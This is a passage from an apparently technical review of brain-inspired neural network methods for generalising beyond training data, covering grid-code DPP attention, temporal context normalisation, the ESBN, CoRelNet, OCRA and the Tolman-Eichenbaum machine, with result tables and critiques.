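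With every gate shut, the expression in square brackets is I, whose determinant is 1, and with every gate open it is V_f. In between, its determinant is the average determinant over random subsets of cells, where each cell is included with a probability equal to its gate. For example, two independent cells with variance 4 and gates at one half have four equally likely subsets, with determinants of 1 (neither cell), 4, 4 and 16 (both). These average 6.25, and the formula also gives (½ × 3 + 1)² = 6.25.

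Training has two steps. The first adjusts only the gates, using the statistics of the training square and no problems or answers. Each frequency's score is then its own term in the sum. The second step passes the 100 cells of the highest-scoring frequency to the network that will solve the problems, and trains that network in the usual way. The other 800 cells are not used. The selected frequency was always one of the three highest.

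Mondal and colleagues call the method DPP attention. The name may mislead readers used to transformers, because the selection happens once, before the network learns the task, and stays the same for every problem. In their published algorithm, the network receives all the cells of the selected frequency, so the gates only rank nine candidate frequencies.

### Why a repeating code carries over

An example on the number line shows why this works. Suppose a number enters the network only as its position in a cycle of 22, so that 23 becomes 1 and 61 becomes 17. A network trained on numbers from 0 to 99 is trained on analogies such as 13 : 17 :: 29 : 33, which it receives as 13, 17, 7 and 11. It receives the test analogy 123 : 127 :: 161 : 165, from the next region, as the same four numbers. The two problems are identical to the network, so it doesn't need to be able to extrapolate.

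Multiplying the numbers has the same effect. Multiplying 23 : 27 :: 61 : 65 by nine gives 207 : 243 :: 549 : 585, which becomes 9, 1, 21 and 13 on a cycle of 22. The training problem 9 : 23 :: 21 : 35 gives the same four values. The step of 36 in the multiplied problem becomes a step of 14 because the two differ by one full cycle.

The trick depends on the length of the cycle. With a cycle of 357, the test numbers 123 and 127 would enter the network unchanged, and it would never have seen either. It would also never have seen the cycle restart, whereas a cycle of 22 restarts four times between 0 and 99.

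The two-dimensional case depends on how many complete copies of the triangular pattern fit into the training square of 100 by 100 locations. The formula gives each copy an area of 1.155 times the square of the stripe period, or about 575 locations at the highest frequency.

| Frequency | Stripes repeat every | Copies of the pattern in the training square |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 357 units | 0.07 |
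| Third highest | 45 units | 4.3 |
| Second highest | 32 units | 8.7 |
| Highest | 22 units | 17 |

At the highest frequency, every location in the test regions has almost the same code as some location in the training square. For example, the code for (110, 110) is almost the same as the code for (21, 7).

The table also shows why the determinant selects some frequencies over others. Over the training square, cells of the lowest frequency pass through only a fifteenth of their pattern, so many stay nearly silent and others rise and fall together. Cells of the highest frequency pass through the whole pattern many times, each with a different timing. Mondal and colleagues describe this as higher variance and lower correlation. The rule therefore favours frequencies whose cycle fits inside the training data, and these are the ones that generalise, although the rule uses no information about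 the test regions. With a training range of only 10 units, even the shortest cycle would not fit, so there would be no good frequency to select.

The network may succeed with scaling because an enlarged parallelogram is still a parallelogram, and its corners still fall on codes that the network knows. Mondal and colleagues give a different reason: when a pattern grows by the right factor, a high-frequency cell's response turns into that of a lower-frequency cell, so the code as a whole preserves relations across scales. That is true of the nine frequencies together, but this explanation is less likely because the network that solves the problems receives only one of them.

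### Near-perfect analogies and sums

Mondal and colleagues used two standard designs for the network that solves the problems, an LSTM with a single layer of 512 units and a transformer with six layers. Each network receives A, B, C and one of the seven options, and returns a score. It scores every option this way and chooses the one with the highest score. The researchers trained separate networks on the analogies and the arithmetic, and the reported accuracies are averages over three networks of each kind.

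With DPP attention, both the LSTM and the transformer were nearly perfect on the translation and scaling analogies in all nine regions. Both were also nearly perfect on addition. On multiplication, the LSTM reached about 65%, and the transformer showed a similar pattern.

Mondal and colleagues compared these with four other LSTMs that received the same grid code. One used all 900 cells, and another used dropout, with a random half of the cells blocked. A third was trained with a penalty for every open gate, and the fourth used temporal context normalisation, which rescales the inputs within each problem. All four performed much worse. On translated analogies, the LSTM with all 900 cells did worst, although it had fitted the training problems. On scaled analogies, Mondal and colleagues reported that DPP attention had an advantage of nearly 70% in average accuracy over each of the four. On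 multiplication, all four stayed under 20%, not far above chance.

The transformer without DPP attention also did poorly on distant analogies, and it scored only 20% to 30% on arithmetic. Its own attention mechanism could in principle have learned to ignore the low frequencies, but training doesn't reward this because the low frequencies help on the training problems.

Each condition had only three networks. This hardly matters for differences as large as these, but it would matter for finer comparisons, such as the ranking of the rivals.

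### Which part did the work

The results so far come from combining a code with a selection rule. To test the code, Mondal and colleagues replaced it with either one-hot inputs, in which each location has its own unit, or a smoothed version in which neighbouring units also respond, much as place cells do. They kept the determinant objective and added a trainable layer to process the new inputs. Both kinds of input need so much memory that the group could test only the nearest regions. The smoothed inputs did nearly 30% better than the one-hot inputs, but both did far worse than the grid code.

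Even without DPP attention or any of the other remedies, on translated analogies the grid code scored about 25% more than the alternatives, which all scored close to chance. The code alone therefore helps a little, but most of the gain comes only with the selection rule.

A further ablation kept both the code and the determinant but merged the two training steps. The gates and the problem-solving network then learned together, and the network received all the cells, weighted by their gates. Accuracy on the analogies fell to between 30% and 60% for translation and between 20% and 40% for scaling. Both versions used the same objective, but the merged one lacked the hard cut that removes eight frequencies altogether. Even with small weights, the low frequencies apparently still carried enough information about location to reduce the network's accuracy.

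If most of the gain comes from the hard cut, a designer who understood the problem could supply one high frequency and leave out the determinant. The determinant would then be useful because it makes that choice automatically. Ordinary methods would struggle to do so, since comparing the nine frequencies on held-out problems from the training range doesn't show how they perform outside it.

Two further comparisons would show whether the brain contributed anything specific. The first would compare the triangular pattern with other repeating codes. The argument about cycles applies to any code that repeats within the training range, including a single set of stripes or the remainder after division by 22. One-hot inputs are a poor test of whether the triangular pattern matters, because the unit for a new location has never been active in training and failure is almost certain. Mondal and colleagues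 list stripe-like "band cells" among the codes that future work could compare.

The second missing comparison is a network that receives the coordinates as plain numbers. The article's comparison networks all receive either the grid code or some form of one-hot input. Analogies and additions are linear problems, in which the right option makes C + B − A − D (for analogies) or A + B − C (for additions) equal to zero. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions if the training data extend in all directions. A ReLU network given plain coordinates might therefore solve the distant analogies without a periodic code.

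### Why multiplication is harder

Mondal and colleagues attribute the weaker result on multiplication to how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. For A, B and the correct answer, they compared the activity of each of the 100 selected cells in training with its activity in the nine test regions. They measured the difference by cosine distance, which is zero when two sets of values have the same proportions. It averaged 0.0002 for addition and 0.001 for multiplication.

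The second figure is five times the first, but both are tiny, so they are a weak explanation for a gap of about 35 percentage points. The measure also treats each location separately. A, B and C can each look familiar even when the relation between them is unfamiliar, and multiplication seems to break that relation.

Along one coordinate, the highest frequency has an actual period of 22.32 units, so 30 is 7.7 units into its cycle, almost the same position as 8. This mismatch is harmless for addition, since 30 + 30 is 15.4 units into its cycle and 8 + 8 is at 16. Multiplication magnifies it: 30 × 30 = 900 is 7.1 units into its cycle, while 8 × 8 = 64 is at 19.4, so what the network learned from 8 × 8 leads it to the wrong code. If the period were exactly 22, 30 and 8 would have the same position, and so would 900 and 64. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the √2 spacing of the grid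 frequencies, which rarely gives whole-number periods, and would not affect every periodic code.

The training range causes a second difficulty. Answers in training stay below 100, so the problems include 8 × 8 but not 15 × 15. They also leave out every other product of two numbers that are both about 15 units into their cycle, because the smallest such product is 225. The addition problems do cover every combination of positions in the cycle, because two positions add up to at most 44.

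The 65% result is still well above those of the rival models, and Mondal and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for some purposes, such as the approximate multiplication that young children can do before they learn multiplication at school. They do not claim that it matches a real multiplication procedure.

### What one frequency leaves out

Within a single frequency, two locations a full cycle apart have the same code. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) describes this limit for a memory built from cycles, in which moments a full cycle apart give the same reading. In a complete grid code, the other frequencies resolve the ambiguity. DPP attention discards them, so at the highest frequency the space of 1,000 by 1,000 locations contains about 1,700 near-copies of every place.

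The multiple-choice format hides this loss because the wrong options are random. Each has about a 1 in 575 chance of having nearly the same code as the right answer, so with six wrong options, about one problem in a hundred is affected. If the wrong options had been exactly one cycle away from the answer, the network could only have guessed.

In a second version of the experiment, the networks had no options to choose from and had to produce all 100 activities of the answer's code themselves. The LSTM with DPP attention did this with almost no error on analogies and addition in every test region. On multiplication its mean squared error was 0.11, against about 0.17 without DPP attention. So the network does more than eliminate bad options, but it computes only a position within a cycle. In the example with a cycle of 22, it could work out that the answer to 700 + 265 is at position 19, but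 19, 41, 63 and every further step of 22 share that position with 965. Recovering the actual sum would require another component.

This makes the success at long range less surprising. The designers chose a code that translation barely changes, so the trained network only receives inputs similar to those it was trained on.

The method also needs inputs that are already positions in a plane, and the relevant relation between them must be a straight step. A family tree or a ring of seasons does not have this form. A photograph does not either, and another system would first have to extract coordinates from it.

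### The reviewers and the replies

eLife publishes its reviewers' comments along with an assessment by its editors. In August 2023 the assessment of the first version by Mondal and colleagues called the work important and the evidence convincing, but added that the generality of the approach was unclear and the comparison with earlier work limited. The assessment of the final version, published a year later, drops both reservations and raises the evidence to compelling, the second-highest grade on the journal's scale. It also credits the model with human-like generalisation in arithmetic. For addition that is fair, within the limits of multiple choice. For multiplication it is generous.

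The reservations came from reviews of the first version, titled *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Codes Supports Out of Distribution Generalization*. One reviewer wondered whether the model was "really quite bespoke". The reviewer argued that grid codes naturally suit shifts, enlargements and rotations but that other changes would need other codes, and that the article did not explain how a learner acquires such codes or picks the right one. The inputs were whole numbers, which are easy to encode. With other material, most of the problem might have to be solved in the encoding.

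Mondal and colleagues replied that other structures, such as trees and rings, might have their own grid-like codes, and pointed to models that learn such codes from experience. DPP attention would need changes to work with some of these codes, because it relies on cells that fall into separate frequencies. They agreed that how to choose between codes is an important question that their work does not address, and suggested that the brain's systems for attention and control might make the choice.

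The same reviewer called the comparisons "a bit of a straw man", because an LSTM or a transformer whose training included shifted problems might learn to handle shifts without DPP attention. This is a serious objection, since varied training data are the standard remedy for poor generalisation in machine learning. The published reply does not address it. A simple test would be to train a network on, for example, the regions 0–99 and 300–399 and evaluate it on the rest.

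The other reviewer asked how the results compared with other groups' best results. Mondal and colleagues replied that they knew of only one earlier network study of this simple form of analogy, in which some of the same researchers had built the solution into the network by hand. Without a shared benchmark, the size of the improvement depends on comparison models that the group chose and trained itself.

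That reviewer also asked how a biological network could carry out the determinant rule and whether experiments could test for it. The grid code is a standard model of real cells, but neuroscientists have not observed a determinant rule operating in the entorhinal cortex. To argue that the rule is biologically plausible, Mondal and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm by Bozkurt and colleagues that maximises a determinant in a network with biologically plausible learning. They assume that the problem-solving part of their model corresponds to prefrontal and parietal regions. They also predict that when an animal or a person performs a task confined to a small part of a space, high-frequency grid cells should increase their firing more than low-frequency ones.

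In a later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) interpret grid cells differently, as codes that let an animal track its position accurately by path integration, within the constraints of biology. The animal needs several frequencies together because it cannot use a single one to distinguish between many similar-looking places. The version of the code that worked on analogies had this information removed. The predicted shift towards high-frequency cells would therefore hinder an animal that still had to find its way home. Recordings from grid cells during a task confined to one corner of an arena could show whether the shift happens.

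## Normalising within a problem and binding items in memory, tested on visual rules

The grid code worked because it turned distant problems into input values that had already appeared in training. Temporal context normalisation has a similar effect without a special code, because it rescales the inputs of each problem using their own average and spread. It performed poorly compared with DPP attention in the grid-code experiments, but it had produced large gains on images, and it became a standard part of a series of networks that learn visual rules. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, taking the idea from physics rather than from the brain. A law that physicists find on Earth also holds in distant galaxies because it does not depend on location, and Webb and colleagues wanted networks to learn rules with the same property.

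### Rescaling each problem by its own numbers

A small network, the encoder, first turns each image in a problem into a list of numbers. Normalisation then works through the list one position at a time. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of that number over the images of the problem, and replaces each value z by

γ (z − μ) / σ + β.

Training sets the gain γ and the shift β, which are the same for every problem.

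Suppose a problem has three images, and one of the encoder's numbers is 1 for the first, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the values become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before the gain and shift. The numbers 101, 102 and 103 give the same result, as do 10, 20 and 30. The later layers receive the same values for all three problems, so a rule learned on one works on the others.

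For the analogy 3 : 5 :: 10 : 12, the normalised values are −1.24, −0.69, 0.69 and 1.24, which are symmetric about zero. Every correct analogy A : B :: C : D of this kind has this symmetry because A + D equals B + C, so the mean lies halfway between A and D and also halfway between B and C. Changing the last number to 15 breaks the symmetry and gives −1.13, −0.70, 0.38 and 1.45. The network only has to learn to recognise the symmetry, which is the same however far the numbers are from the training data.

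However, this guarantee applies to the encoder's outputs, not to the pictures. If the encoder responds nonlinearly to a square's width, equal steps in width produce unequal steps in the response, which distorts the mirror image.

### Analogies between green squares

Webb and colleagues built a test called the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge. Each image shows one green square on a grey background. The square's brightness, width, horizontal position and vertical position each have 42 levels. An analogy changes one of these properties, for instance from a narrow square to a wider one. The network chooses among seven images to complete the analogy, so chance accuracy is about 14%.

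The networks trained on levels 1 to 7 of every property, so they saw small, dim squares towards the upper left. Five test regions each covered the next seven levels in turn, ending with large, bright squares towards the lower right. A separate test multiplied the training levels by a factor from 2 to 6. Apart from the normalisation, all networks had the same design, an encoder followed by an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a gated memory. The scores are percentage accuracies averaged over eight networks.

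| Normalisation | Training region | Next region | Furthest region | Levels doubled | Levels times six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each problem | 99.1 | 77.0 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 48.7 |
| Across the LSTM's units | 100.0 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 44.1 | 18.3 |
| Across a batch of unrelated problems | 99.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 18.3 | 21.2 |
| None | 94.8 | 23.9 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 16.7 |

Without normalisation, the networks were barely above chance one step outside the training region. Normalising within each problem worked far better, but accuracy still fell 22 points at the first step. The method would be exact if the encoder's responses were linear, but the encoder had learned only from small, dim squares, and any error it makes on other squares carries through to the answer. This agrees with the view of Rocha and colleagues that an exact step cannot correct errors from a fitted component on the same inference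 path.

The method also depends on marking where each problem begins and ends. When Webb and colleagues normalised over windows of five images instead of four, so that each window mixed two problems, accuracy fell to 55% in the training region and to 32% in the furthest one. In a second dataset, where each problem has a row of example images and a row to complete, accuracy on unfamiliar values was 74% when they normalised each row separately, 68% when they normalised the whole problem, and 62% for the dataset's original baseline. They suggest that research on how people divide experience into events might offer a way to find such boundaries, but they set the boundaries in their own networks by hand.

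Some tasks need the information that normalisation removes. In another experiment, networks predicted the next frame of a video of a moving square that changes size, which requires the square's actual size. Webb and colleagues therefore saved the mean and standard deviation and used them to reverse the normalisation after the prediction. When trained on squares 3 to 13 pixels wide and tested on squares up to 31 pixels wide, the normalised network had a mean squared error of 0.0056, compared with 0.0675 without normalisation.

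### A memory with two columns

Normalisation turns unfamiliar sizes into familiar ones, but an unfamiliar shape is not just a larger or smaller version of a known one. Applying a rule to new shapes requires binding. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) presents the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which does this by keeping an image's appearance separate from its role in the problem.

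The ESBN has two streams that interact only through a memory with two columns. In one stream, an encoder turns each image into 128 numbers. The other is an LSTM controller, which never receives those numbers. For every image, the network adds a row to the memory, with the encoder's numbers in the value column and a key from the controller in the key column.

When the next image arrives, the network compares it with every stored value by a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Similar images score high. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the controller receives the weighted average of the stored keys. If the images are a star, a moon and another star, the controller gets back the key it produced for the first image when the second star arrives. It can learn that this key means the first item has returned, which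 is enough to identify the pattern ABA. The signal would be the same for a fish, a boat and a fish.

If the memory holds a single row, softmax gives that row a weight of 1 however poor the match. The network therefore adds a confidence value, which it computes from the score before softmax. This matters when the task is to judge whether two images are the same, because only one image is in memory when the second arrives. Without the confidence value, the ESBN scored 50% on that task, which is chance. A version without confidence values but with one learned row already in memory scored 100%, because a poor match then retrieves the learned row.

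### Four rules and a hundred characters

Webb and colleagues tested the network on 100 characters from the Unicode set, each as a small grey image. There were four tasks:

- In same/different, the network decides whether two characters are identical.
- In relational match-to-sample, it sees a pair of characters and picks which of two other pairs has the same relation, "same" or "different".
- In distribution-of-three, a second row contains the three characters of the first row in any order, and the network finds the missing one.
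- In identity rules, the first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network completes the second row in the same way.

The identity rules come from a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues. Seven-month-old infants listened to syllable sequences such as "ga ni ga" and then recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Neural networks of that period tended to tie the pattern to the syllables they were trained on.

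The researchers withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 of the 100 characters from training and built the test problems from the withheld ones. For same/different they also withheld 98, leaving two characters and four training problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten networks, with the most characters withheld for each task. The transformer and the LSTM both used temporal context normalisation.

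| Task | Characters in training | Chance | ESBN | ESBN without normalisation | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 2 | 50 | 100.0 | 50.1 | 72.3 | 54.8 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 5 | 50 | 95.0 | 51.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |
| Distribution-of-three | 5 | 25 | 99.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| Identity rules | 5 | 25 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 67.1 | 62.5 |

Four other baselines, two of them with external memories of their own, also fell well short of the ESBN in these conditions. The gap depends on how many characters the networks trained on. With 85 withheld, leaving 15 for training, the transformer scored between 92% and 100% on every task. The ESBN's main advantage is therefore that it learns a transferable rule from very few items. It also learns quickly, reaching near-perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 updates on all four tasks, while most of the other networks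 needed thousands on the three harder ones.

The column without normalisation shows that the ESBN's results depended on normalisation as well as memory. Without normalisation, the ESBN failed to learn same/different, even when no characters were withheld. On relational match-to-sample, it scored 86% with no characters withheld and fell to chance with 95 withheld. Its performance stayed almost the same only on the identity rules. Webb and colleagues point out that some of these networks failed to converge and might have done better with more tuning. Normalisation also helped nearly every baseline, raising the transformer's same/different score with 95 characters withheld from 74% to 100%.

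Other checks support the idea that the controller learned roles. In a network trained on distribution-of-three, the keys for the first three positions were almost the same for unseen characters as for training ones. The network also worked when its encoder was an untrained layer with random weights. In the hardest conditions, this version scored 100%, 94%, 100% and 100% on the four tasks, while a transformer with the same random encoder scored close to chance on all of them. So the ESBN only needed the encoder to give different characters different numbers, without learning anything about their shapes.

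### Where the brain comes in

The model borrows an idea about how the brain might bind items, rather than a measured firing pattern like that of grid cells. Webb and colleagues relate their model's memory to a proposal that the hippocampus binds items through lasting changes in synapses, the mechanism it uses to store episodes. In a companion paper, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) make the same connection and interpret the controller as a form of working memory, the short-term store that researchers often associate with the prefrontal cortex. Another link to that region is a 2013 model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia by Trenton Kriete and colleagues, in which one group of neurons acts as a pointer to another.

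Webb and colleagues say their two-column memory is most similar to the Differentiable Neural Dictionary, a machine-learning memory from 2017. They changed the design so that the controller no longer received the images directly. Sinha and colleagues found that this split was probably decisive, because a network that read from its memory in the same way but kept everything in a single store did little better than a plain LSTM.

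Rocha and colleagues accept that an external memory can bind new items, but they count it among designs with hand-built structure. The ESBN learns its keys in training, but its designers built in the separation that makes them useful. Training alone can apparently produce something similar, since researchers have found symbol-like mechanisms inside language models, but the ESBN's baselines did not learn one from a few hundred problems.

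### Keeping only the similarities

Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, asked which parts of the ESBN were necessary and built CoRelNet, a network without the ESBN's controller, keys or memory that grows step by step. CoRelNet encodes and normalises all the images of a problem, computes the similarity of every pair by a dot product, applies softmax to each row of the resulting table, and passes the table to a small feedforward network.

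Before softmax, an idealised table for the pattern ABA looks like this, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A star, a moon and a star give this table, and so do a fish, a boat and a fish. The pattern ABB gives a different one. The last network only has to learn which table goes with which answer. New shapes produce tables that already appeared in training, much as the grid code gave distant locations representations similar to those in training.

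CoRelNet matched or beat the ESBN on the four original tasks. It also beat the ESBN on a set of games devised by another group, in which networks train on shapes made of five squares and are tested on shapes made of six. In one game, the network must judge whether the top and bottom rows follow the same pattern. CoRelNet scored 97.7%, the ESBN 81.1% and a transformer 50.3%, which is chance. On a plain same/different game, CoRelNet scored 94.7%, the ESBN 60.9% and the transformer 96.3%. These scores are averages over ten networks.

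Kerg and colleagues then tested the parts of the remaining design. Giving the last network the encoded images in addition to the similarities made generalisation worse, because it could then fit details of the training shapes. An untrained random encoder was sufficient, as it had been for the ESBN. A plain dot product favours identical items, at least when the encoded lists have similar lengths. Generalisation got worse when Kerg and colleagues let training transform the two items differently before comparing them. Training could have restored the plain comparison by making the two transformations equal, but it did not.

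They withheld rules as well as shapes. In one task the networks trained on rows of four with at most two different characters, such as ABAA, and were tested on rows with three. CoRelNet was nearly perfect on this and on a version of match-to-sample with unseen triplets. It did much worse after training without any rows of the forms ABAA and ABAB. Leaving out only one of those forms did not cause this drop, so the network could combine patterns it had seen in training but could not supply a component missing from all of them.

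CoRelNet scored 47%, against 89% for the transformer, on a game with four possible answers, depending on whether two objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither. This is probably because its single similarity score per pair mixes the two properties. When irrelevant background colours were added to the original tasks, CoRelNet failed with a random encoder, and with a trained encoder it often needed strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages it from using too many features. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) also criticises CoRelNet for representing only relations between pairs, and replaces it with a design that builds relations between groups.

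The result is awkward for the biological claim. The controller, the stored keys and the step-by-step retrieval are the parts of the ESBN that resemble episodic memory, and a network without them does at least as well on these tasks. The remaining parts are the normalisation, which came from physics, and a symmetric comparison whose result is passed to the decision stage without the images. Kerg and colleagues do say that brains seem to separate relations from sensory detail. That general idea can still be called brain-inspired, but an engineer could also reach it by studying the tasks.

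The memory might still be useful where the number of items varies. CoRelNet's last network takes a table of fixed size, so a problem with ten images instead of nine would need 100 inputs instead of 81. The ESBN reads one image at a time, and its design has no such limit. But none of the four tasks changes the number of images between training and testing, so the scores do not show whether the ESBN would stay accurate if that number changed.

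### Several objects in one picture

Both networks receive each character as a separate image in a fixed order, so the scene has already been divided into objects for them. To remove this help, later work in the same line of research used slot attention, a method for finding objects that other researchers published in 2020. Slot attention starts with a few random lists of numbers, called slots, which compete over several rounds for regions of the image. Training rewards slots that together let a decoder redraw the image, and each slot usually ends up representing one object.

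In *Learning to reason over visual objects*, Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023) passed slots through temporal context normalisation to an ordinary transformer that was not limited to similarities. They tested this Slot Transformer Scoring Network (STSN) on matrices of geometric figures modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing panel from eight options. On the I-RAVEN dataset it scored 95.7%, just ahead of a rival's 95.0%. In a version without dropout, which scored 93.4%, removing the slots lowered accuracy to 71.0% and removing the normalisation lowered it to 86.5%.

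Training and test problems in I-RAVEN come from the same source, but a larger dataset, PGM, also has harder splits in which they differ. STSN scored 98.2% on test problems like those in training, and 78.5% when training used every second value of each property and the test used the values in between. When training used the lower half of the values and the test used the upper half, it scored 20.4%, against 12.5% for guessing and 22.1% for the best earlier model. Slots and normalisation therefore did not give the transformer a rule that held beyond the range of values it was trained on. Mondal and colleagues had trained the slot component to redraw images with a wider range of values, so unfamiliar images are unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. They trained only one network on each split, but the drop is too large for chance variation to explain.

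*Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) restored the restriction to similarities in the next model, OCRA. The model uses slots to locate the objects and records each object's features separately from its position. For each pair of objects, it computes the dot product of their features, then adds the two positions to identify which objects the similarity belongs to. A transformer receives only these pair descriptions and works out the rule.

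Webb and colleagues tested OCRA on the four ESBN tasks, now with all the characters in one picture and each shifted at random by up to five pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on five characters and testing on the other 95. The last two models also received their objects from slots.

| Task | OCRA | Slots and transformer | Slots and ESBN | Slots and CoRelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
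| Same/different | 88.0 | 68.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 85.3 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Distribution-of-three | 86.4 | 60.6 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Identity rules | 92.8 | 78.3 | 50.3 | 43.5 |

Accuracy collapsed for the ESBN and CoRelNet, and was poor even with no characters withheld. Both designs depend on a fixed order of items, but slots come out in a random order, so the first item in one problem need not correspond to the first in the next. OCRA recovers the order from the items' positions in the picture. Mohit Vaishnav and Thomas Serre had already found that small shifts of the characters, or random noise in the images, lowered the ESBN's accuracy considerably.

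Ablations on two of the tasks confirm that the dot product matters. OCRA scored 85% on relational match-to-sample and 93% on identity rules. When Webb and colleagues replaced the dot product with a learned operation that also gave a single number for each pair, the scores fell to 51% and 48%. The benefit therefore comes from the built-in comparison, not just from reducing each pair to one number. Training slot attention only on the reasoning tasks lowered the scores almost as much, to 59% and 53%. The full model had first trained on 180,000 unlabelled pictures of other characters, so although it learned the rule from five characters, it had already seen others.

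OCRA's lead shrinks outside these tasks. In a version with rendered three-dimensional objects, the networks learned from small and medium rubber cubes and were tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in new colours. OCRA scored 93% on match-to-sample and 77% on identity rules, while the simpler combination of slots with a transformer scored 88% and 79%. On a collection of 23 visual puzzles, with 1,000 training examples for each, OCRA was about level with the simpler combination on puzzles about sameness and about three points behind on those about spatial arrangement, where a comparison that detects sameness is less useful.

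An independent test was less favourable. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, compared OCRA and five other models, including a general image model pretrained on captioned pictures, with a standard convolutional network. The four tasks come from research on animals and children and range from finding a matching shape to relational match-to-sample, which few species can do. They trained each model on 28,000 outline drawings, then tested it on 13 other sets with the same rule but different-looking shapes, such as filled shapes or outlines with a gap. The object-based models often separated the objects correctly even in unfamiliar styles, which helped them outperform the convolutional network on the simpler tasks, but they still struggled on the harder tasks and styles.

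## The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine: separating the map from what is on it

The ESBN and its successors bind items to roles, but the roles are only positions in a short list. Finding a way through a town is harder, because the places are connected and each movement leads from one to another. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) proposed that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex solve this by keeping knowledge of how places are connected separate from knowledge of what is at each place. The connections follow the same pattern in every town. Someone who has walked around many city blocks knows that four right turns lead back to the start, even in a city they have never visited, and has to learn only which shops are where.

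The researchers built this separation into a neural network. They named it after the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued that animals form cognitive maps, and the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus links memories.

### Walking on a graph

The machine's task takes place on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node holds one object, such as a banana, chosen at random from a list of 45. An agent wanders from node to node, and at every step the network receives the current object and the action that led there, such as "north". It must then predict the object at the next node. It receives no coordinates or picture of the graph, and it doesn't choose the route. The same format covers a family tree, where the nodes are people and the actions are relationships such as "sibling" or "grandparent".

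Knowing the layout in advance saves a great deal of exploration. Whittington and colleagues illustrate this with a small hexagonal world of 19 nodes and 42 links, in which a walk of 18 steps can visit every node. After that walk, a "node agent", which knows how such worlds are laid out, can predict what lies at the end of all 42 links. An "edge agent", which lacks this knowledge, has to travel along each link before it can predict where it leads. The gap is wider in larger worlds, such as an 11 by 11 square with 121 nodes and 220 links.

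### Closing a loop, step by step

The machine works with three quantities. A location code, g, stands for the entorhinal grid cells. A sensory input, x, says which object is present. A memory, p, stands for the hippocampal place cells and combines the other two, so that each of its units is active only when one particular location unit and one particular sensory unit are both active. Each step of the walk runs as follows:

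1. The action changes the old location code into a new one.
2. The new code retrieves the memory that the machine stored at that location, and the memory gives a predicted object.
3. The real object arrives, and the machine combines it with the location code into a new memory.
4. The machine stores this memory by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, which is called Hebbian learning.

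A toy version needs only two location numbers, each either +1 or −1. A step east or west flips the sign of the first number, and a step north or south flips the sign of the second. The agent starts at a banana and walks around a square.

| Action | Location code | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (+1, +1) | banana |
| South | (+1, −1) | tree |
| East | (−1, −1) | book |
| North | (−1, +1) | door |
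| West | (+1, +1) | to be predicted |

The machine makes the prediction by taking the dot product of the current code with each stored code. The banana's code scores 2, the tree's and the door's score 0, and the book's scores −2. So the machine predicts a banana, although the agent has never walked from the door to the banana.

Two numbers are enough only for this tiny world, because two steps east produce the same code again. The actual machine has 120 location units in five groups, which can learn patterns at different spatial scales. It also corrects the errors that build up in path integration by looking up places where the current object appeared before and adjusting the location code accordingly.

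Two kinds of weights store the two kinds of knowledge. The rules for changing the location code, which are the sign flips in the example, sit in slow weights that gradient descent adjusts over hundreds of worlds. The record of which object is where sits in fast Hebbian weights, M, which change at every step according to

M_new = λM + η(p − p̂)(p + p̂)ᵀ.

In this formula, p̂ is the memory the machine predicted from the location code alone. If the prediction was right, p − p̂ is zero and the machine stores nothing new. By the end of training λ is 0.9999, so a memory keeps about 82% of its strength after 2,000 steps. When the agent enters a new world, the fast weights are reset to zero and the slow weights do not change.

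The slow weights must give different places different codes, so that their memories don't mix, and must produce the same code for a place whichever route leads there, so that the machine looks up the right memory. In a family tree, for instance, "uncle" has to change the code in the same way as "father" followed by "brother", but differently from "brother" followed by "father".

The separation of the map from what is on it, the multiplication that forms a memory and the Hebbian rule are built in by hand, while the model learns the location codes and the effect of each action. Training gave many location units a periodic pattern like that of grid cells, although researchers dispute whether and why such patterns appear in trained networks.

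### Three kinds of world

Whittington and colleagues tested the machine on problems that psychologists associate with the hippocampus. In transitive inference, the nodes form a ranking of four to six items. After a walk through the ranking A > B > C > D > E, the machine answers "B" when asked what is three above E. In family trees of 15 or 31 people, it can identify Fran as Bob's niece, given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother. The third kind of problem uses a two-dimensional grid, either square with 64 to 121 nodes or hexagonal with 61 to 127.

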